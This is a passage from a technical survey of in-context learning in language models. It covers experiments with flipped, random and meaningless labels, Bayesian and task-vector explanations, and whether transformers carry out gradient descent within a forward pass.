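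$$\frac{1}{\text{width}\times\text{depth}^3}.$$

In every example the width equals the depth, so a formula with the two variables swapped fits the examples equally well. The width and depth differ in the query, and for a width of 100 and a depth of 200, the swapped formula gives four times as much bending as the original.

A score of 1 means the predictions follow the correct formula, and −1 means they follow the exchanged one. With the right names, the median score ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 across formula types. Swapping the names made the scores negative, and removing the names brought the median to 0. The models were clearly using prior knowledge of beams and similar subjects.

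In 12 of the tasks, the researchers then replaced some or all of the five examples with examples that had unequal inputs and followed the exchanged formula. With all five replaced, the median score fell from 0 to −0.86 without names and from 0.89 to −0.24 with names. The models differed widely in how much they relied on the names over the examples. On a scale from 0 (names have no effect) to 1 (examples have no effect), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.04.

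Ma, Chen and colleagues compared this shift with Bayesian updating. After $k$ contradicting examples, their ideal observer gives the correct formula a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-kb)}},$$

where $a$ expresses the initial trust in the names and $b$ the weight of each contradicting example. In prompts with 20 examples, they fitted $a$ and $b$ on cases with up to 5 contradictions and predicted the influence of the names for 8, 12, 16 and 20. For four of the five models, the correlation between predicted and observed values was at least 0.87. DeepSeek-V3.2 deviated from the predictions. This is a fairly mild test, because the influence of the names falls as contradictions accumulate, and any two falling curves will correlate well over four points.

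The gradual shift also depends on an assumption about errors in the data. The examples in these tasks are exact, so a single example that contradicts the correct formula rules it out, while the exchanged formula still fits all of them. A learner that was sure one of the two formulas held exactly would switch after the first such example. The models behaved more like a learner that expects some examples to be wrong, which is reasonable for real measurements.

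### One pass or explicit calculation

The theorems describe a single pass through the network, which turns the prompt into a prediction using a fixed number of layers. A language model writes a number token by token, so even a direct answer such as 15.93 may take several passes, but this is still close to the theory. All the results so far come from prompts that asked only for a number.

A model that reasons in steps writes intermediate results into its context, where later passes can use them, so its computation grows with the length of the text. With a code interpreter, a model can also run a regression program. If it then fits a line perfectly, this shows that it chose and used a suitable method, but not that its layers carry out least squares.

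Writing out the reasoning doesn't always help. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning for 16 models on nine sets of pattern-finding tasks, two of them numerical. Direct answers were more accurate by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The models' main weakness was in stating the rule behind the examples; they were better at applying it. The distance between the examples and the answer also mattered, since reciting Shakespeare's sonnets before answering usually lowered accuracy. Reasoning models have improved greatly since then, so the size of this gap is mainly of historical interest.

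Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 60 scientific problems that it solved in writing. Each problem required a textbook formula. Adding ten examples generated by the same formula made the model derive its answer from the formula less often, by 6 to 20 percentage points depending on the field. In one economics problem, the model had to calculate the benefit to consumers when two firms compete. With examples, it drew a straight line between the two cases with the nearest quantities and got 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5. It left out how steeply demand falls with price, which also affects the benefit.

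The effect of examples on accuracy varied by field. In economics, where the model usually recalled the right formula, accuracy fell from 88.3 to 72.7 percent. In geoscience it rose from 55.3 to 68.7 percent, partly because the examples corrected mistakes in how the model applied its formulas. Three other models showed the same pattern in both fields. When Jang and colleagues disguised the scientific terms, accuracy without examples dropped to between 2.5 and 14 percent, and ten examples raised it to between 22 and 40 percent. The model could therefore learn something from the numbers alone, but it was much less accurate than when familiar terms let it recall what it had already learned.

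Ma, Chen and colleagues suggest that Bayesian updating explains this loss of recall, since examples should reduce the influence of prior knowledge. That explanation seems incomplete, because the examples agreed with the formula and so should have made an ideal learner more confident in it.

In a separate run, Ma, Chen and colleagues let their five models reason before answering and found no substantial gain in accuracy. But they used only five examples and a small reasoning budget, and the datasets had between 4 and 30 variables. Five examples cannot determine the coefficients of a linear function with 30 variables, so the run doesn't show whether reasoning helps when there are enough examples to fit. The models in these experiments also couldn't run code. With an interpreter, any model that can write a few lines of Python could match linear regression's error of 0.12 in Vacareanu and colleagues'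 test.

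## Does the account fit few-shot prompting in ordinary language?

The account only partly fits ordinary few-shot prompts. Language models do learn from the input-output pairs, and larger models learn more from them. But much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from helping the model identify a task it can already do. For example, a model trained on a lot of French and English can already translate between them, so *maison → house* and *chat → cat* only have to show that the task is translation.

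### Recognition as Bayesian inference

Xie and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. In their example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. They argue that biographies in the pretraining text typically give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and that a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing to continue such a text well. They call this hidden property the document's concept. A model that has learned to infer concepts from documents can also infer them from prompts.

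The prediction is then an average over concepts $\theta$, weighted by how likely each one is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta.$$

The Bayes-optimal predictor has the same form for functions as for concepts, so the two accounts differ mainly in the prior. If the prior covers only tasks that occur in the pretraining text, learning from a prompt amounts to picking one of those tasks.

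One obstacle is that prompts don't look like ordinary documents. A prompt listing people's nationalities may put "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German", which a biography seldom does, and such jumps can mislead the model about the concept. Under the theorem, predictions approach the best possible ones as examples are added, provided the evidence within each example outweighs the effect of the jumps. If each example multiplies the odds of the right concept against a rival by $e^{0.5}$ on average, and a jump divides them by at most $e^{0.3}$, the odds grow by an average factor of at least $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, per example. Over 50 examples, that compounds to about 22,000. If a jump could divide the odds by $e^{0.6}$, this theorem would not apply.

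The inputs provide some of this evidence. A list of famous people makes a biography likely before any nationality appears. In Garg and colleagues' definition, by contrast, the inputs come from the same distribution whatever the function is, so only the input-output pairs carry information about the task.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network without attention, on artificial text generated from five concepts. Both learned in context, and with the smallest vocabulary the LSTM was right 96 percent of the time, against 85 percent for the largest transformer. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining. This may be because five concepts is a very small pool, rather than because models can only recognize tasks. Raventós and colleagues' transformers also failed on new functions after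 training on a small pool, but succeeded after training on tens of thousands.

### What should happen when the labels change?

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two abilities. In task recognition, the model's prediction depends on the inputs and labels in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. In task learning, the model uses the pairs to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

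Changing the labels should tell the two apart. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. These are the accuracies one would expect from a model with only one of the abilities:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About 50 percent |
| All flipped | High | Close to 0 percent |
| Meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar" | About 50 percent | High |

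In the first three rows, a prediction is correct if it matches the review's true sentiment, but in the last row it is correct if it uses the new labels as the demonstrations do.

### Random labels

In the best-known test, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. They gave 16 demonstrations to six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. Their 26 datasets covered classification and multiple-choice questions, though they tested the largest models on only six datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

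Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered the scores of most of the models by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly from the input. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. The model then uses the mapping from inputs to labels that it learned in pretraining.

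Random labels are a weak test, though. In a two-way task, about half are correct by chance, so they give the model no evidence against the mapping it already knows. When Min and colleagues made every label in the demonstrations wrong, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test and disagreed with the earlier study's conclusion. They used Llama and Falcon models, with as many demonstrations as fit into the prompt. The earlier study had recorded only whether the top answer was right, but they also measured the probability each model gave to the correct label. Random labels lowered the average log-likelihood on all nine tasks for the largest model, Llama 2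 with 70 billion weights.

On film reviews the drop was 0.51, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct label by 0.6. If that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.57, for example, the model is far less certain, but the correct label is still the most likely, so accuracy doesn't change. Kossen and colleagues also found that random labels do more harm in longer prompts and larger models, while the earlier study had mostly used short prompts and small models.

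Their best evidence for learning comes from a task that could not have been in any model's training data. They collected private messages between two of the paper's authors and had the models predict who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than chance. A model may have learned from pretraining that people differ in style, but it could learn which style belonged to which label only from the demonstrations.

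### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because the demonstrations contradict what the model has already learned. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in six two-way classification tasks, for example by labelling positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. They gave the models 16 demonstrations per class. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. Reversing every answer would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7 percent, so most of its answers matched the flipped labels. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about 50 percent, and small models hardly changed their answers.

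Large models lost little accuracy when the labels were "foo" and "bar", while small models lost much more. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, OpenAI's code-davinci-001 was close to chance with these labels and its successor exceeded 80 percent. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, helped models learn meaningless labels but made them less likely to follow flipped ones. It raised the accuracy of the smallest version of Google's PaLM by 9.6 points on meaningless labels. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy, scored against the original labels, fell as low as 31 percent without instruction tuning but never clearly below 50 percent with it.

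Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern on 16 datasets. With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance, but accuracy did not improve with more demonstrations or a larger model. With meaningless labels, it improved with both. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and Meta's 66-billion-weight OPT did about as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones. So GPT-3 could learn new labels, although it couldn't reverse familiar ones.

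A Bayesian learner would have the same order of difficulty. Suppose pretraining makes the flipped mapping a million times less likely than the usual one, and each demonstration favors the flipped mapping by a factor of ten. After six demonstrations the two are equally likely, and after twelve the flipped mapping is a million times more likely. With arbitrary labels, the learner has no strongly favored mapping to overcome. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, though more slowly than correct ones.

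But a Bayesian learner in this example would become certain, and the language models did not. Kossen and colleagues found that even smaller models did better than chance on flipped labels, which contradicts the claim that small models ignore them. However, the models' confidence levelled off well below the level it reached with correct labels, even when the prompt was full. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. These models could only take short prompts by later standards, so the conclusion may not hold for thousands of examples.

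The order of the demonstrations also mattered. When half had correct labels and half had flipped ones, the predictions leaned towards whichever half came last. A learner that expects the task to change partway through would give recent examples more weight, and that expectation is reasonable for ordinary text, where the topic often changes. This behavior is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but it doesn't fit a theory in which each prompt contains a single function.

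### Newer models

Small open models from 2024 and 2025 still have trouble with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on eight classification tasks. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, eight correct demonstrations raised average accuracy from 69.5 to 79.3 percent, while eight with flipped labels lowered it to 52.8 percent. On film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels 52.6 percent of the time, so it neither consistently predicted the true sentiment nor learned the new rule.

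The paper's main result, a "semantic override" rate of exactly zero in thousands of predictions, is much weaker evidence. The paper defines an override as a prediction that matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so even a model that reversed every label perfectly would score zero. The prompts also kept an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, so a model that ignored the flipped examples was following that instruction. And eight demonstrations may be too few, since the models followed the flipped labels more often when given more demonstrations.

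*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a more positive result. On tasks where the answer depends on understanding a given text, such as detecting hate speech, all of its models learned flipped labels, including models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights and some that use little or no attention. Models based on attention improved the most as demonstrations were added. It isn't clear which differences between the two studies best explain their different results.

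*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) describes a failure that is easier to trigger. In one task, a model reads a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and has to answer "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", six models with up to 8 billion weights answered "dog" for at most 12 percent of the dogs. With balanced labels, they were right 51 to 86 percent of the time. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42 to 67 percent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 percent.

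Liu argues that this rules out Bayesian accounts, because a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. I don't think it does, because eight nonsense answers in a row are good evidence that the next will be nonsense too, even if they don't show which word it will be. Likewise, a function that always returns "cat" perfectly fits eight demonstrations labelled "cat". The experiment does show that the labels in the prompt strongly limit the possible answers, and recognising a familiar task would not explain this by itself.

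None of these label tests covers the largest models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence comes from Ma, Chen and colleagues' numerical tasks, in which most of the models shifted gradually towards examples that contradicted familiar variable names.

### Vectors that carry a task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) showed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that one of a model's internal vectors can often replace all the demonstrations. They run the model on several demonstrations followed by a dummy query and an arrow, and copy the vector at the last arrow. They then run the model on a bare prompt, such as "chien →", and insert the copied vector at the arrow. If the model answers "dog", the vector has supplied the task and not the answer, since the first prompt did not contain *chien*.

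In symbols, if $S$ is the set of demonstrations and $x$ the query, the model's prediction is approximately

$$M(S, x) \approx f\big(x;\,\theta(S)\big),$$

where $\theta(S)$ is the task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a test for whether such a vector has formed. The model's accuracy with the vector has to come close to its accuracy with the demonstrations, and it has to exceed the accuracy with neither.

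Eric Todd and colleagues introduced a related method at about the same time. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that their function vectors come from attention heads. They record each head's output at the end of the prompt and average it over many prompts for the same task. To find the heads that matter, they shuffle the labels in a prompt, which makes the demonstrations useless, then replace one head's output with its average and measure how much this helps the model recover the correct answer. They sum the average outputs of the most effective heads to get the function vector, which they can add to the model's internal vector in a new prompt.

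These results match the form of the function account, since the context selects a function and the model applies it to the query. However, the vector could either identify a task that the weights already store, such as translation from French, or hold the parameters of a newly fitted function, like the slope and intercept of a line. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) adds that such experiments don't by themselves distinguish a fixed direction for a task from an operation that depends on the input. For example, a fixed direction towards English nouns might be enough to get from *chien* to "dog" if the model already knows the word.

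Recognition explains much of the evidence from language tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks and six models. The vectors produced the correct past tense 82 to 98 percent of the time and the correct plural 85 to 100 percent, but spelled words backwards correctly only 3 to 39 percent of the time. Accuracy at naming a thing's broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", was 8.5 percent in one Llama model and 90.2 percent in one Gemma model. The paper attributes such gaps to how well each model can already do the task.

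Whether a vector works also depends on the token it is taken from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that vectors that work in a new prompt tend to form only at the colons right before the answers. At other tokens, the same procedure usually gives a vector with little effect. In the study's tests, function vectors did not work at all on Gemma 3, although the method worked on other models.

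### Where the vectors fail

Numerical functions are a better test of learning, because a model cannot have stored every linear function in advance. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the small transformers that Garg and colleagues had trained on sampled functions. These models predict badly on prompts longer than any in training, so Saglam, Yang and colleagues tested whether inserting a vector for the function would help on such prompts. Neither function vectors nor a similar method helped.

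Saglam and colleagues then gave every attention head its own weight in the sum and used gradient descent to choose weights that reduced the error. With a separate vector for each layer, this worked for linear functions as well as for language tasks. The heads' outputs therefore contained the information about the function, but simply adding up a few heads did not recover it. The result doesn't show that the transformer itself combines the heads this way, since the researchers chose the weights.

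*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests a possible reason for such failures, conjecturing that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. In the simplest case, the combination is an average, and the demonstrations (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 would become (0.5, 0.5) → 0.5. The correct function, $2x_1 - x_2$, fits this pair, but so does $x_1$, and at the query (3, 1) the first gives 5 and the second gives 3. One blended example can be enough to recognize that the task is translation, but not to determine two coefficients.

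Some evidence from inside models supports both abilities. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified separate attention heads for each. The recognition heads move the model's internal vector towards the region for the possible labels, and the learning heads then turn it towards the correct label within that region. Removing the recognition heads made the model less able to identify the possible labels, while removing the learning heads mainly made it choose the wrong label from among them.

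The paper treats task vectors as a form of recognition. But in its experiments, vectors built from the learning heads had more effect on open-ended answers, while vectors built from the recognition heads mattered most for classification with fixed labels. So finding a vector that transfers a task does not by itself support either account.

The two abilities may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked them through pretraining and found that they compete, and that models learned worse in context when the competition was stronger. The researchers then combined two small models, adjusting how much each contributed, and outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

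### Do language models run gradient descent?

Von Oswald and colleagues' construction shows that attention can carry out gradient descent, but not that language models do so. Damai Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models do, after finding similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning on real datasets. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) disputes this, partly because in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples.

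The test used Llama with 7 billion weights and eight demonstrations from a collection of news articles categorized by topic. It measured how much the model's probabilities varied when the demonstrations were reordered. In-context learning was far more sensitive to order than any of three versions of gradient descent, whose sensitivity decreased as training went on.

This is good evidence that in-context learning in this model is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against gradient descent in general. Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, whereas the layers in von Oswald and colleagues' construction fit a much smaller model, such as a linear function, by gradient descent within a single forward pass.

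Some forms of gradient descent also depend strongly on order. For example, if the function $wx$ starts with $w = 0$ and $w$ is updated after each example with a learning rate of 0.5, the examples 1 → 1 and 1 → 3 give $w = 1.75$ in this order and 1.25 in the reverse order, so the later example counts for more. The study measured gradient descent only after every 20 passes through the demonstrations. A single pass might have come closer to the language model's behavior.

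In more recent work, Dherin and colleagues defend a weaker claim. They describe a context as an implicit change of weights and show that this change can be exactly one gradient step on the squared error. Their proof requires linear attention, a single linear layer after it, and specially chosen weights. They say an exact result appears to be unattainable for general nonlinear networks. The evidence that pretrained language models run gradient descent on their demonstrations therefore remains weak.

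### Training on text

*Ghost in the Kernel* objects that most of the theory assumes training on tidy input-output prompts. It also cites the small effect of random labels as a sign that this theory misses something. In its own theory, the context is a sample of inputs without outputs, and the model has to infer from their distribution how to respond to a query.

This covers prompts without example answers, but it leaves outputs out of the context entirely. Flipping the labels therefore cannot change the prediction, and nothing in the context could show which of two people wrote which messages. The main theorem also requires very long contexts, because with $N$ training contexts it uses $N^3$ samples from each, or a million per context when $N = 100$. Training relies on known outputs for the queries, so the theory doesn't describe ordinary pretraining either.

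The gap between ordinary text and tidy prompts may be smaller than the objection suggests, since ordinary text includes glossaries, tables and lists of questions with answers. Xie and colleagues' theory addresses the gap directly, because its model trains on whole documents and only later receives prompts. But the theory assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, and that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts behind that text. The second assumption is plausible for translation, but doubtful for a task like identifying which of two strangers wrote a message.
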